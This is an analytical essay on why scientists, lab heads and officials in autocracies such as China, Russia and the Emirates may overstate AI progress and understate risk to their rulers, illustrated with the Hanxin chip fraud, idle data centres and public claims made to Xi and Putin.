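# How scientists and state AI labs in autocracies report progress and risk to their rulers

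## Rulers, state AI labs and the argument to be tested

An autocracy is a state whose people cannot remove their government through fair, competitive elections. Some of the states that put the most effort into artificial intelligence are autocracies, China above all. In each, a ruler or a small group around him decides how much money AI research gets, who runs it and what happens to those who fail. Few such rulers can judge the technology for themselves. They learn about it from officials, who learn about it from the people building it, and the builders have a stake in what the ruler is told. Do the builders have reason to make their systems look more capable and less dangerous than they are?

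The argument is hard to settle because governments almost never publish what a ruler hears in private. Claims about what rulers are told can rest on documents or on parallels from other fields, such as grain harvests or weapons, but for AI they rest mostly on reasoning from people's incentives.

### One-man rule and its alternative

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) classifies 280 autocratic regimes from 1946 to 2010 by who controlled policy, the choice of leaders and the security apparatus. Other scholars still use this classification. A regime is dominant-party if a ruling party had control, military if the armed forces did as a body, and a monarchy if a royal family did. In a personalist regime, one man, who may be a general or a civilian, has discretion over policy and appointments. A general who jails or kills the officers who could restrain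 him will tend to be classified as a personalist ruler rather than a military one.

In an institutionalised autocracy, the opposite of a personalist one, a party, an army or some other body can hold the ruler back. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, give Mexico under its long-ruling PRI as an example, and Mobutu's Zaire and Saddam Hussein's Iraq as personalist contrasts. They treat harshness separately, counting the Soviet Union after Stalin as a "hard" autocracy that was nonetheless fairly institutionalised, and Venezuela under Hugo Chávez as a softer regime with highly concentrated power. A party or army with real power usually has its own inspectors, files and career ladders, so bad news has more than one way to reach the ruler.

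Personalist regimes rose from 23 per cent of all dictatorships in 1988 to 40 per cent three decades later, according to testimony published by CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank. But these percentages depend heavily on who classifies the regimes. Blattman and colleagues compared six measures of personalism and found correlations between 0.12 and 0.46, mostly around 0.2, while eight measures of autocracy itself correlated at 0.73 or better. Scholars therefore agree much more on whether a state is an autocracy than on whether one man runs it. Even Mao's rule is classed as personalist on some measures and institutionalised on others.

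### Russia, North Korea, China and the Emirates

Russia is easy to classify today. Political scientists at the University of Oslo, interviewed for Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common*, describe Vladimir Putin's government as personalist, and Blattman and colleagues say that he has systematically removed the checks on his power. Researchers still disagree about when Russia became an autocracy. The Loop's *Before categorising autocracies, we need to count them accurately* compares several data sets, one of which classes Russia as an autocracy in every year from 1992 and another as a democracy until 2004.

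The Oslo group's list of personalist dictatorships also includes North Korea. The Harvard economist David Yang (2024), in *China*, groups it with the Soviet Union under "Autocracy 1.0", his term for regimes that rely on fear and in which little reliable information moves in either direction. Personalist regimes often fall with their founder, but the Kim family has handed power down twice.

Experts disagree about how to classify China. The data of Geddes and colleagues end in 2010, two years before Xi Jinping took over the Communist Party, so their classification does not cover his rule. The Oslo scholars now call China personalist with little hesitation. Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, more cautiously write that it "seems to be shifting" that way from a regime built around an institutionalised party. Yang describes a party apparatus that still gathers information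 and sorts officials, but worries that it is decaying. The safest description is an institutionalised autocracy moving towards one-man rule, with much of the old party apparatus still in place.

The Oslo scholars list the United Arab Emirates as an absolute monarchy, alongside Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The Loop's *Autocracies need better adjectives; try using 'rule-compliant'* groups it with Singapore as an "institutional autocracy" with high state capacity. Both labels can be right, since the first describes who holds power and the second describes whether the government keeps to its own rules. Neither is enough to determine whether anyone outside the ruler's circle can check what a lab tells him, which would be the most useful thing to know.

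### The labs, and the way up

In this report, a state AI lab is one that the state founds, funds or steers. Some are public institutes, such as the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which builds the Falcon language models and belongs to the emirate's government research council. Others are university groups that depend on state grants, and some are firms. The Russian state is the majority owner of Sberbank, the bank behind the GigaChat chatbot, but ownership is only one way to tie a firm to a government.

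Yang describes another, using the work of Martin Beraja and colleagues on Chinese facial recognition companies. Local police buy more of the companies' software after political unrest. Firms that win these contracts get access to the state's camera footage, which helps them write better software for private customers too. Yang argues that in an economy where the state can seize a business, being useful to the regime's survival is a kind of insurance. Yang does not say so, but it follows that such a firm has a strong interest in *looking* useful.

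News from any of these labs passes from the researcher to the lab head, then to a ministry or security service, and finally to the ruler's office. Each person's motives are inferred from their position.

The researcher knows the most because she has seen the failed training runs and the tests where the model behaved unexpectedly. Good results earn her a bonus, a promotion or a place on the next project, while a bad one may look like her own failure. If she publishes, she also has the best reason to be honest, because researchers elsewhere may try to repeat her results, and misreporting them could damage her reputation.

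Her lab head has to think about budgets. Reporting good news gets him chips, staff and a hearing in the capital, while reporting bad news gives a rival lab a chance to get them instead. He seldom needs to invent anything, because he chooses which results to report to his superiors.

The ministry official who approved the lab's funding will share the credit if it succeeds and face questions if it fails. An official in a security service may want the system for surveillance, which gives him a reason to praise it. He may also try to win favour by exposing a rival's failure, so officials do sometimes report bad news.

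The ruler's own staff handle the report last and must summarize it for a man with little time. They gain from a pleasant meeting and lose if the news is unwelcome, so they have a reason to leave out bad news. But they lose far more if he later learns that they hid something, which gives them a reason to include it.

The ruler can be misinformed even if nobody on this chain lies. Suppose a lab has eight test results, and the researcher, the lab head and the official each pass on only the better half of what they have. The researcher passes on four results, the lab head two and the official one, so the ruler's office receives an accurate report of only the best result.

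### The dictator's information problem

In 1998 the economist Ronald Wintrobe named this general problem the dictator's dilemma. As Blattman and colleagues summarise it, people who fear reprisal censor themselves, and the ruler loses information he needs to survive. Jacob Nyrup, one of the Oslo scholars, asks readers of Science Norway to imagine having Putin as a boss during the war in Ukraine: "You'd much rather tell him that it's going well". In an interview with the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, Erica Frantz, who helped draw up the 2014 classification, linked personalist rule to misperception inside a closed inner circle.

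Egorov and Sonin explain why every other source of information has drawbacks for the ruler. A free press would tell him what is going wrong, but it would also tell his subjects, who might then act on it. Secret services keep the facts private, but a ruler who depends on them ends up sharing power and spoils with them. A ruler with oil money can tolerate bad information for longer. Egorov and Sonin's earlier work with Sergei Guriev found that dictatorships with more oil tend to have less media freedom, which has some bearing on Russia and the Emirates.

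A ruler also has to choose who sifts the reports. Egorov and Sonin argue that a competent subordinate is better at telling a real threat from a false one, but also better at judging when the ruler is weak and the subordinate would gain by changing sides. An insecure ruler therefore knowingly picks someone loyal but mediocre. Personalist rulers have reason to feel insecure. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 per cent of them faced exile, prison or death on losing power, compared with 37 per cent of leaders in dominant-party regimes.

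The evidence for this trade-off is mixed, even within China. Egorov and Sonin cite Bai and Zhou's finding that the Cultural Revolution removed the most competent members of the country's elite. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim found that the party avoided the trade-off after Mao through job rotation and promotion, but Shih, Adolph and Liu found that connections mattered a great deal at the very top. Mattingly used data on 12,000 military appointments and found that loyalty came to matter more relative to combat experience when the regime's worries shifted from foreign enemies to domestic ones. If that pattern holds for AI, a ruler who wants AI for war would hire people better able to judge it than a ruler who wants it for policing. Nobody seems to have tested this.

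Yang divides the problem into incentives and information. A ruler with unlimited power cannot make a believable promise about how he will use it later, including a promise that people who report problems will be safe. He also gets less information as he tightens control. During the Great Leap Forward, local Chinese officials exaggerated good conditions, partly to signal loyalty, and Yang counts the resulting information failure among the causes of a famine that killed an estimated 30 million people.

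But Yang's larger claim is that China after Mao found a way to tolerate a good deal of information. The centre allowed some protests, angry posts online and village elections because it learned from them. It promoted local officials for economic growth and held them back for unrest, both of which it could observe, however imperfectly, without knowing how each county was run. This is the best reason to doubt that autocrats are always uninformed. But the method depends on measurable outcomes, and it's unclear what the equivalent of growth or protests would be for a language model.

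### The argument

Put together, these incentives give an argument that analysts have pressed against China in particular, though it should apply wherever one man decides:

1. The ruler rewards breakthroughs with money, rank and protection.
2. People outside the lab find claims of progress hard to check.
3. Whoever carries a warning upwards pays for it.
4. The dangers of AI are hard to explain to someone without technical training. An example is loss of control, meaning a system that acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot stop or reverse.
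5. Nothing outside the reporting chain corrects the report.
6. Therefore the ruler thinks that his AI is stronger and safer than it is.

A ruler's belief that the country's AI is stronger than it really is has different causes from the belief that it is safer than it really is. Scientists and labs tend to overstate progress because breakthroughs are rewarded and hard to check. They tend to understate risk when the dangers are obscure and people who report bad news are punished. A ruler could easily be misled about one and well informed about the other. The only condition both errors need is a lack of outside correction.

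Any of the five premises can be false while the others hold. The ruler may not reward breakthroughs. Yang reports that under Xi, loyal implementation of central policy has become a much stronger predictor of promotion, and an official who follows that rule might prefer a lab that meets its plan to one that promises breakthroughs. Also, not every claim is hard to check. Beraja and colleagues were able to measure a fall in unrest after police adopted facial recognition, and a police chief can see whether the cameras find the people he is looking for. A model's general ability and the value of a weapon that has never been used are harder to judge.

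Scientists have more reason to warn a ruler when hiding a danger is riskier for them than admitting it, for instance when an accident would soon expose whoever kept quiet. A visible accident also makes the danger much easier to explain. Outside correction may exist too, through a party with its own inspectors, a rival ministry, foreign scientists who test a published model, or evaluators whom the ruler appoints for the purpose. The type of regime should matter most for outside correction, and the premise that there is none is most likely to hold in North Korea and much less certain in China.

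The list also omits the assumption that the ruler believes what he reads. Wintrobe's dictator has every reason to know that people flatter him, and the one in Egorov and Sonin's account chose his mediocre adviser on purpose. Both would discount the reports. A ruler might discount them so much that he thinks his AI is weaker than it is, so the conclusion follows only if he discounts too little. If he cuts every lab's claims by a third, the honest lab also looks worse than the boastful one, and next year it will boast too. Discounting is less useful for judging danger. He can halve a claimed test score, but if the memo leaves the risk out, he has only his own suspicion to go on.

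## Why competition for state money rewards large claims

Lab heads compete for chips and money, and the officials who choose between them seldom see the test logs. How much a lab head misleads the officials depends on what he could win and what happens if someone finds out.

### Four things people call hype

Suppose a lab's model solves 40 of 100 engineering problems. If the lab head tells the ministry that it will solve 80 by next year, and believes it, that is sincere optimism. Reporting only the 20 mechanics problems, of which the model solved 18, is selective reporting, as is comparing the new model with a rival's old one. Relabelling is presenting a foreign company's free model, slightly adjusted, as home-grown. Fabrication is reporting that the model solved 80 problems when it solved 40.

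Cao (2008), in *從「漢芯事件」看中國的科學腐敗*, an essay on corruption in Chinese science, writes that in 1989 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences counted hiding unfavourable data as fraud, along with altering or inventing data. In 1992 the Academy put some milder practices, such as presenting a guess as a fact, in a separate category, and scientists still disagree about how serious those are.

Punishment affects the four kinds of exaggeration differently. It does not deter sincere optimists, because they don't think they are exaggerating. Competition still favours them, since a ministry that funds the boldest of ten honest forecasts will tend to pick the one that overestimates most. Selective reporting is hard to punish because every sentence in the report is true, and an inspector can prove it only with the results that the lab withheld. Relabelling usually leaves evidence in the accounts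 or the product. Fabricators have the most to fear from a check because they have no excuse if someone repeats the test, so they need to be the most confident that nobody will.

### Who hands out the money in China

Chinese AI labs can get state money in several ways. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) lists state-led investment funds, including an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, as well as grants from the National Natural Science Foundation and the provinces. Cities from Shanghai to Shenzhen have set up their own state-backed labs and pilot zones. Local governments also buy drones and "smart city" systems, and they issue vouchers that pay part of a company's computing bill. RAND's analysts think that private firms account for most of the growth in Chinese AI and that state support, though sometimes wasteful, helps them. A company with paying customers has to satisfy them as well as the state,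 which a public institute mostly doesn't have to do.

Some funders examine claims more closely than others. When China founded the National Natural Science Foundation in 1986, it copied the American system of peer review, in which other scientists score each proposal. According to Cao, the foundation funded only about 17 per cent of applications. It also punishes cheating. Its 2024 notice of misconduct cases, *国家自然科学基金委员会监督委员会关于2024年学术不端行为案件处理结果通报（第一批）*, describes an applicant who arranged for people to gather the names of likely reviewers and then lobbied several of them by phone and text message. He didn't get the grant, and the foundation barred him from applying for three years and from reviewing for five.

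Cao quotes a saying among Chinese scientists that small money gets a big review and big money gets none. Senior members of the national academies usually run the largest projects, and he writes that they tend to favour themselves, their students and their own institutions. His account dates from 2008 and may not describe the newer AI funds well. But if the pattern has lasted, officials give the least scrutiny to the largest projects, where a false claim would bring in the most money.

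### When an inflated claim pays

A lab that cares only about its expected winnings will inflate its claim when

Δp × G > q × L

G is the size of the grant, Δp is how much the inflated claim adds to the chance of winning it, q is the chance of exposure, and L is the loss from exposure.

Suppose a lab is competing for a grant of 100. It has a 50 per cent chance of winning with an honest claim and a 70 per cent chance with an inflated one, so inflating adds 20 to its expected funding. Exposure would cost the lab 150 in repaid money, lost posts and grants it could no longer apply for. If the chance of exposure is 10 per cent, the expected loss is 15, so the lab gains on average by inflating. At 20 per cent the expected loss is 30, so it loses on average. The break-even point is 20 divided by 150, or a little over 13 per cent.

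Exaggeration can spread even among labs that start out honest. Suppose two equal labs compete for a grant worth 100, and if only one inflates its claims, it has a 0.7 chance of winning and the other has 0.3. The honest lab can get back to 0.5 by inflating too, which raises its expected funding by 20. Whatever the other lab does, each gains 20 by exaggerating. Once both have done it, their odds are even again, but both now risk exposure and the ministry has two inflated reports.

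The size of the grant matters a great deal if the penalty has a ceiling. With a grant of 1,000 and the other numbers unchanged, inflating is worth 200. That exceeds the loss of 150, so a scientist would gain from it even if exposure were certain. Real penalties grow with the fraud, since a ministry can demand its money back, but the loss of a career is the same however large the grant was. A lab that is about to close has even less to lose.

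The formula leaves out honesty, so it can't predict how many labs cheat. Many people won't lie for a grant whatever the odds. The formula does show which changes would tempt those who might lie.

### What changes when the ruler announces the result

If the ruler presents the lab's breakthrough to the nation as his own success, as Juan Perón did in 1951 with Argentina's Huemul fusion project, anyone who later exposes the lab also embarrasses him. An auditor who already had doubts now has a reason to audit something else. In the example, the chance of exposure only has to fall from 20 to 10 per cent for the lab to gain by inflating its claims.

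The ruler may also be angrier when he learns the truth, which raises the lab head's loss from exposure but may still not deter him. If the ruler's speech cuts the chance of exposure to 5 per cent and doubles the loss to 300, the expected loss is still only 15. The ruler may prefer a quiet closure to a public punishment, because a trial would remind everyone what he had announced, and the lab head may count on this.

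The same thing can happen under an institutionalised autocracy when a ministry or city government makes the announcement. But a minister has rivals who would enjoy his embarrassment and may be free to investigate, while a personalist ruler has no such rivals. This is an inference from the positions people hold. Nobody has measured how much less often auditors examine work that a ruler has praised.

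### Research spending that appeared at the tax threshold

The best measurement of relabelling in China comes from company taxes. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examines InnoCom, a programme that cuts the corporate tax rate to 15 per cent for firms that qualify as high-tech, compared with a standard rate of 25 per cent since 2008. From 2008, small firms had to spend at least 6 per cent of their sales on research and development to qualify, medium firms 4 per cent and large firms 3 per cent. For a firm just below its minimum, a small increase in this spending lowers the tax rate on all its profits.

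The study used tax records for about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. Large numbers of firms reported spending just enough on research to qualify for the tax cut. If they had ignored the programme, their spending would have spread out smoothly across the thresholds. Small firms clustered only at 6 per cent, medium ones only at 4 and large ones only at 3. Large foreign-owned firms had their own tax breaks before 2008 and showed no such cluster, but they developed one at 3 per cent after the government removed those breaks. It's hard to think of an explanation other than the tax cut.

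Some of the extra research was real, but firms had also relabelled other costs as research. Chen and colleagues detected this by using Chinese accounting rules, which class research as an administrative expense, along with office equipment and business travel. If a firm records travel costs as research, its other administrative costs should fall by the same amount, and those costs did drop suddenly at each threshold. For large firms the drop was 0.8 per cent of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Using a model of how firms choose between doing research and relabelling other costs, the researchers estimated that 24.2 per cent of reported research spending was relabelled.

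They caution that the drop could also mean firms really shifted money from administration to research, or started counting research they had previously overlooked. The 24.2 per cent figure therefore depends on reading the drop as relabelling.

Firms seem to have exaggerated only their research spending, the figure an auditor would struggle to verify. Under-reporting sales would also have raised their research share, but Chen and colleagues found no sign of it. Sales are easy to check because the tax office holds invoices from each firm's business partners, and managers prefer not to report low sales because their superiors judge them by the figure. This pattern fits what the inequality predicts when some false figures are more likely to be exposed than others.

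This is only a parallel for AI labs. The firms were manufacturers, many of them private, and they had to meet a fixed threshold, whereas labs competing for a grant have to beat each other. Officials in rich democracies also worry about relabelling for tax purposes. Still, even by this estimate, about three-quarters of the reported research was real in a system with special audits, so a reader in Beijing would have been more wrong to dismiss all of it than to believe all of it.

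### The chip with the sanded-off name

Fabrication is rarer, or at least people find less of it. The best-documented Chinese case in computing is the Hanxin chip. In the early 2000s the government wanted a home-grown digital signal processor, a chip that phones and cameras use to handle sound and images. China Daily's *Chip scandal hurts high-tech push* (2006), drawing on New York Times reporting, cites industry officials who said the government was pressing scientists to produce one fast. Chen Jin, an engineer with a doctorate from Texas, joined Shanghai Jiaotong University in 2000 and presented one in under three years.

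According to Cao, Chen Jin bought ten Motorola chips through his brother in the United States in August 2002, had migrant workers sand off the Motorola name, and had a packaging company print "Hanxin" in its place. The Shanghai city government's press office hosted the chip's launch in February 2003. A panel that included members of the national academies certified that the chip had reached an advanced international level, and Chen's company announced more than a million orders.

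He became dean of a new school of microelectronics and received one of the education ministry's most prestigious posts. China Daily reports that by 2004 the national planning commission, the Shanghai government and two ministries were funding his work. Cao puts the total at more than 40 projects and over 100 million yuan.

Cao points out that anyone who had tested the chip and compared the results with products on the market would have recognised the Motorola chip, and that anyone who had asked which factory made it, and for whom, would have found that the million orders didn't exist. Yet Semiconductor Digest (2006) notes that the government had said its own appraisers tested the chips. The university later said that Chen Jin had deceived the experts, while Cao claims that he got well-known ones to sign false appraisals. Either way, the claim survived for three years because nobody with the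 authority to check it did so properly.

People inside Chen Jin's project exposed it. China Daily describes a dispute between Chen and some colleagues, who began writing to the government. The Christian Science Monitor's *Research fraud rampant in China* credits the exposure to an assistant who seems to have feared being blamed along with him. Cao says that informants wrote to more than 40 national and local government departments, which ignored them. On 17 January 2006 a detailed account appeared online. The university called it a fabrication and reserved the right to sue.

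The Register's *Chinese academic fired for 'faking' chip designs* (2006) reports that the science ministry started an investigation that same month, and that on 12 May the university announced that the chips were fake and dismissed him. The government cancelled the project, demanded its research money back and permanently banned him from state research. Nobody had prosecuted him when Cao wrote his essay two years later.

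To explain why a trained engineer would take such a risk, Cao compares Chen Jin to a character in the film *Raise the Red Lantern*. A rich man's fourth wife pretends to be pregnant, expecting that if he visits her every day she soon will be. Cao suggests that Chen hoped the grants would let him hire people who could design a real chip before anyone looked closely at the false one. Someone with this plan would think exposure much less likely than an outsider would. Labs that announce a model before it works may be reasoning the same way, and some will get it working in time, so nobody will ever learn that the announcement was false.

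The Hanxin case partly supports the argument about announcements. City and ministry officials had publicly endorsed the chip, and the South China Morning Post's *Mainland chip exposed as a fake* called its exposure a major embarrassment to the government. Tip-offs to dozens of offices brought no action. But the government eventually investigated and published the result. China had a collective leadership in 2006, and no single leader had staked his reputation on the chip. A similar fraud under a personalist ruler might have lasted longer, and if it lasted long enough, it would be missing from any list of exposed frauds.

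### Computing centres without customers

Local governments now compete over AI mainly by building data centres. In 2022 Beijing launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a plan to serve the richer east from data centres in western provinces, where power is cheap. Local governments rushed to take part, using subsidies and special bonds, according to Caixin's *For China's Local Governments, AI Won't Replace Real Estate* (2026). Even provinces outside the plan joined in. Shaanxi built 22 large data centres in a bid to become one of the official hubs, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*. A Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025) found that state spending on such centres, as recorded in procurement documents, rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024.

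Much of the capacity is idle. Four of Reuters' sources put use at 20 to 30 per cent. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) reports that by June 2026 China had more than 500 AI computing centres running and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. It also reports that a research institute belonging to Inspur, a large server maker, put average use at about 30 per cent. A government think tank compared the hours customers used chips with the hours the chips were available, and put use at 36.8 per cent for 2025.

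Global Times' *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* cites an industry ministry figure of 71.4 per cent for the "overall utilization rate" of the country's computing facilities in June 2026. But The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026) reports that Study Times, a newspaper of the Communist Party's training school, gave the same figure as the occupancy rate of server racks, which can be full of idle servers.

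Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) explains that people in the industry use "utilisation" in at least five senses:

- whether the racks hold equipment
- whether the equipment is switched on
- how hard the chips are working
- how much of that work goes into training a model, after waiting and breakdowns
- whether anyone pays for it

The official figure and the low ones can therefore both be correct. For example, if 71.4 per cent of racks were full and the chips in them worked a hypothetical 42 per cent of the time, overall use would be 30 per cent. The two sets of figures may not cover the same buildings, however. A briefing that gave Xi Jinping the 71.4 per cent as "utilisation" would mislead him badly without containing an invented number. It is not known whether any briefing has done so.

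Critics also overstate how much computing capacity is idle. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) repeats a Chinese press claim that up to 80 per cent of newly built capacity was unused. Guancha objects to a similar 80 per cent estimate for all data centres because it mixes ordinary web hosting and supercomputers with centres built for AI. Good capacity is scarce. Huxiu quotes Alibaba's chief executive as saying that hardly a chip in its cloud is idle, and describes big technology companies crowding into Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia close to Beijing.

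Very little of this looks like fabrication, since officials are reporting the figures their superiors asked for. According to Huxiu, local officials answer for the money invested, the number of racks and the theoretical peak speed of the chips, while companies care about what an hour of computing costs and whether they can use it.

Some of the overbuilding was probably an honest mistake. According to ChinaTalk's *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, national planners justified the scheme by saying that electricity can make up 70 per cent of a data centre's operating costs. ChinaTalk itself estimates that electricity is about 5 per cent of a large AI centre's total cost over three years, because chips and construction cost far more. A western governor who believed the planners would have overestimated the advantage of his region's cheap power.

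The bad news also reached Xi. At a party meeting in 2025, he asked about AI, computing power and electric cars, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" That year the state planner began to screen new projects and stopped local governments from joining in small ones. In October 2026 Xi warned again about blind competition, in Ulanqab. This is to be expected when anyone who walks into an empty hall can see that it is empty, and when the ruler has praised the goal without vouching for any particular building, so that he can criticize the provinces without taking anything back.

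Knowing about the waste hasn't ended it, though. A year and a half after the screening began, hundreds more centres were on the way. By Huxiu's count, 119 of the 293 cities of the same rank name AI in their plans for 2026 to 2030. *Backlash vs boom* (Frank Chen, 2026) describes the competition also moving down a level, with towns and counties winning data centres from major cities.

### Why rivals so often keep quiet

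One objection is that competition should expose exaggeration as well as encourage it. Labs that lose a grant to a false claim are staffed by angry experts in the same field, and they would gain if the winner were discredited. In the formula, every additional rival would raise q.

A rival may sometimes expose a false claim, but the accuser alone faces retaliation, while all the remaining contenders share the benefit. In another invented example, exposing a false claim frees a grant of 100, which ten labs then have an equal chance of winning, so each gains an expected 10. If the accuser expects retaliation worth 15, nobody speaks, although the ten labs together would gain 85. If the only contenders were the accuser and the lab making the false claim, the accuser would take the whole 100 and would probably speak. Rivals are therefore a better safeguard in a small contest than in a crowded one,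 provided they have not trimmed their own results, which would make them hesitate to invite inspectors into the field.

Scientists who question large claims can face retaliation. The Christian Science Monitor reports that a pathologist doubted a cancer paper by a vice-president of Sichuan University and asked for the evidence behind it. He told the newspaper that he was first offered a lucrative research project, then got harassing phone calls, and that his wife came under pressure at work. The university backed its vice-president, and nobody independent determined whether the paper was sound. The pathologist was close to retirement and had little to lose, unlike most rivals. The newspaper also reports that few review board members would challenge a proposal with "national research" in its title.

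Rivals also have a motive to make false accusations. *Nature Digest*'s *Named and shamed* (2006) describes how Chinese scientists posted accusations on websites because they didn't trust public bodies to investigate, and how unfounded accusations then spread along with the true ones. More than 100 Chinese scientists in the United States asked Beijing for an official body that would investigate fairly. Without one, an official can't easily tell whether a competitor's complaint is true, and ignoring it is the safe choice. This may partly explain why so many offices did nothing about Hanxin.

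In that case the people who talked were insiders who knew about the Motorola chips. Competing chip designers could have bought the same Motorola model and compared the two if anyone had given them a Hanxin to test. Access seems to matter more than motive here. When labs release a model for anyone to download, outsiders can check it, and they soon challenged the claims made for Huawei's Pangu and for K2 Think, a model from Abu Dhabi. Rivals can't check a system that a lab shows only to the ministry.

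## What state-backed AI labs have claimed, and what checks found

Lab heads and company founders sometimes speak to Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin on the record, at conferences, televised meetings and formal sessions where officials take notes. Everyone present knows the public will read about these exchanges, so they are weak evidence of what a ruler hears in private. But they show what people were willing to tell him directly, and outsiders have since tested a few of the claims.

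### What Ren Zhengfei told Xi

Xi met China's leading private entrepreneurs in Beijing on 17 February 2025. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was one of six who spoke. The audience included Alibaba's Jack Ma and Liang Wenfeng of the AI lab DeepSeek. Huawei and Alibaba are both private firms, but Huawei comes closer to being a state AI lab. Beijing hopes Huawei's AI chips will replace American ones, and it supports their development, according to *Huawei's 'Spare Tyre 2.0' and the Limits of US Sanctions* (2025), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI.

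Four days later the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper, summarised the speeches. Citing this summary, Brenda Goh of Reuters reported that Ren had told Xi worries about a "lack of core and soul" had eased. A technology minister coined the phrase in 1999, using "core" for chips and "soul" for operating systems. The other founders sounded just as cheerful. Lei Jun of Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, said that under Xi's leadership there was "nothing that cannot be overcome".

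By then a different version of Ren's speech was already circulating on Chinese social media. In it he called the successes of Chinese technology companies "superficial" and the next five years a "window of life and death". Trivium China's *Huawei founder says China tech sector in danger* (2025) reported this version with a warning that nobody could verify it. According to RUSI, Ren also reportedly promised at the meeting that Huawei would work with 2,000 Chinese firms to reach 70 per cent self-sufficiency across the supply chain by 2028.

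These versions may all be accurate, since one speech can contain a reassurance, a warning and a promise. The party newspaper chose the reassurance, so even the best available document on what a technology chief told Xi about chips is an editor's selection for the public. The leaked version isn't obviously more honest. Trivium expected a warning like Ren's, if genuine, to lead Beijing to give Chinese technology companies more support, so both versions would have served Huawei.

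At least some of Huawei's best AI chips depended on foreign parts when Ren reassured Xi. In October 2025 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, examined several samples of the Ascend 910C, one of Huawei's leading AI processors. According to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), it concluded that the Taiwanese company TSMC had made the silicon that does the computing, and it found older memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC replied, according to the technology site Notebookcheck, that this was the same silicon TechInsights had analysed in October 2024 and that production and sales had since stopped.

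His reported remark could still be true, because worries can ease while a dependence remains, and Huawei already had its own processors and operating system in its phones. "Eased" is too vague for anyone to disprove by taking a chip apart. The 70 per cent target is more testable, but only in 2028, and only if someone first defines which parts of the supply chain count.

Ren has also been modest in public. In June 2025 he told the *People's Daily* that the United States was overstating Huawei's achievements, and he suggested that its chips were still a generation behind American ones. "Huawei is not that great," he said (Fortune, 2025). This seems to show that people in autocracies sometimes admit weakness where the ruler might read it. But Ren also had Washington in mind, and a company under American export controls gains if it seems less of a threat there.

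### Zhu Songchun's bomb and satellite

Zhu Songchun left the University of California, Los Angeles, to run the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed its founding in 2020, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. Zhu also sits on the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body whose members submit proposals to the state.

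In March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT appeared, Zhu proposed that China pursue artificial general intelligence as it had once pursued "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme that produced its nuclear weapons and first satellite. Artificial general intelligence means a system with the broad abilities of a human mind. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at 'Two Sessions'*, Zhu compared the technology's influence to that of the atomic bomb and said that whichever country got there first would hold an "ace in the hole". He also warned that the gap with the United States might keep widening, and asked for national planning of research centres, industries and investment funds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that he made the bomb-and-satellite comparison to high-level state bodies.

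The text of Zhu's request is public, which is unusual, although nobody outside the leadership knows whether Xi read it. Zhu argued that the goal was enormously important and that China was losing. He didn't overstate China's progress, and he reported no test results, so there was nothing for an inspector to check. An argument like his can bring in as much money as a claimed breakthrough, with almost no risk of exposure. If the technology turns out to matter less than he said, that will take years to establish, and he can say that he gave his honest opinion.

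ChatGPT was an odd argument for Zhu's own institute, BIGAI, because it is a large language model, a system that learns from enormous amounts of text, and BIGAI has chosen not to build those. According to CSET, the institute works on an alternative that Zhu calls "small data, big task", which draws on research into the brain and human thought. ChatGPT's success could have persuaded an official to put the money into language models instead. CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* reports that in January 2025 Zhu was still arguing against betting everything on language models and urging China to explore several routes at once, including his own.

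A state may be wise to back more than one approach, and Zhu may well be right. He has every reason to believe in the method he has spent his career on. But an official can't tell from the proposal how much of it is strategy and how much is a lab head defending his budget, and Zhu himself might find it hard to separate them.

Other delegates that month also recommended what their own organisations could provide. Liu Qingfeng, president of the partly state-owned voice recognition company iFlytek, admitted that Chinese models still lagged behind ChatGPT and asked for a public computing platform and more support for domestic AI. Qi Xiangdong, head of the cybersecurity firm Qi An Xin, warned that AI could turn people who don't understand code into hackers. He was right to worry, and his warning is an example of how people do report danger to their rulers when they can offer the remedy, since his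 company sells protection against hackers.

### Gref's exhibits for Putin

German Gref, chief executive of Sberbank, has spoken to Putin about AI in public more often than Ren or Zhu has spoken to Xi. At a televised Kremlin event in July 2023, he told Putin that the bank invested around $1 billion a year in AI and got about $3 billion back. "The scale is serious," Putin replied. Reuters' *Sberbank CEO tells Putin of huge returns on its AI investments* put the return at about 200 per cent, a $2 billion gain on $1 billion invested.

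An accountant can trace the $1 billion through invoices and salaries, but the $3 billion depends on what the bank would have earned without AI. If the bank uses software to choose its borrowers and fewer of them default, somebody has to estimate how much of the improvement came from the software, since some borrowers would have repaid under the old method too, and in a good year most people repay anyway. The bank's own staff are the obvious people to make that estimate. Private banks in democracies announce figures like this as well, and Gref's may have been a fair estimate, but Putin had no easy way to check it.

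Gref sounded quite different two years later, at an AI conference in 2025. When Putin asked whether Sberbank planned to invest in satellites, Gref replied that its AI spending, still about $1 billion a year, left little room for anything else. "It's an extremely expensive toy," he said, according to The Moscow Times' *Sberbank Using AI to Cut 20% of Staff by End of 2025* (2025). Putin urged him to use AI to cut other costs. Gref also announced that the bank would lay off a fifth of its staff after using AI to find "inefficient" workers.

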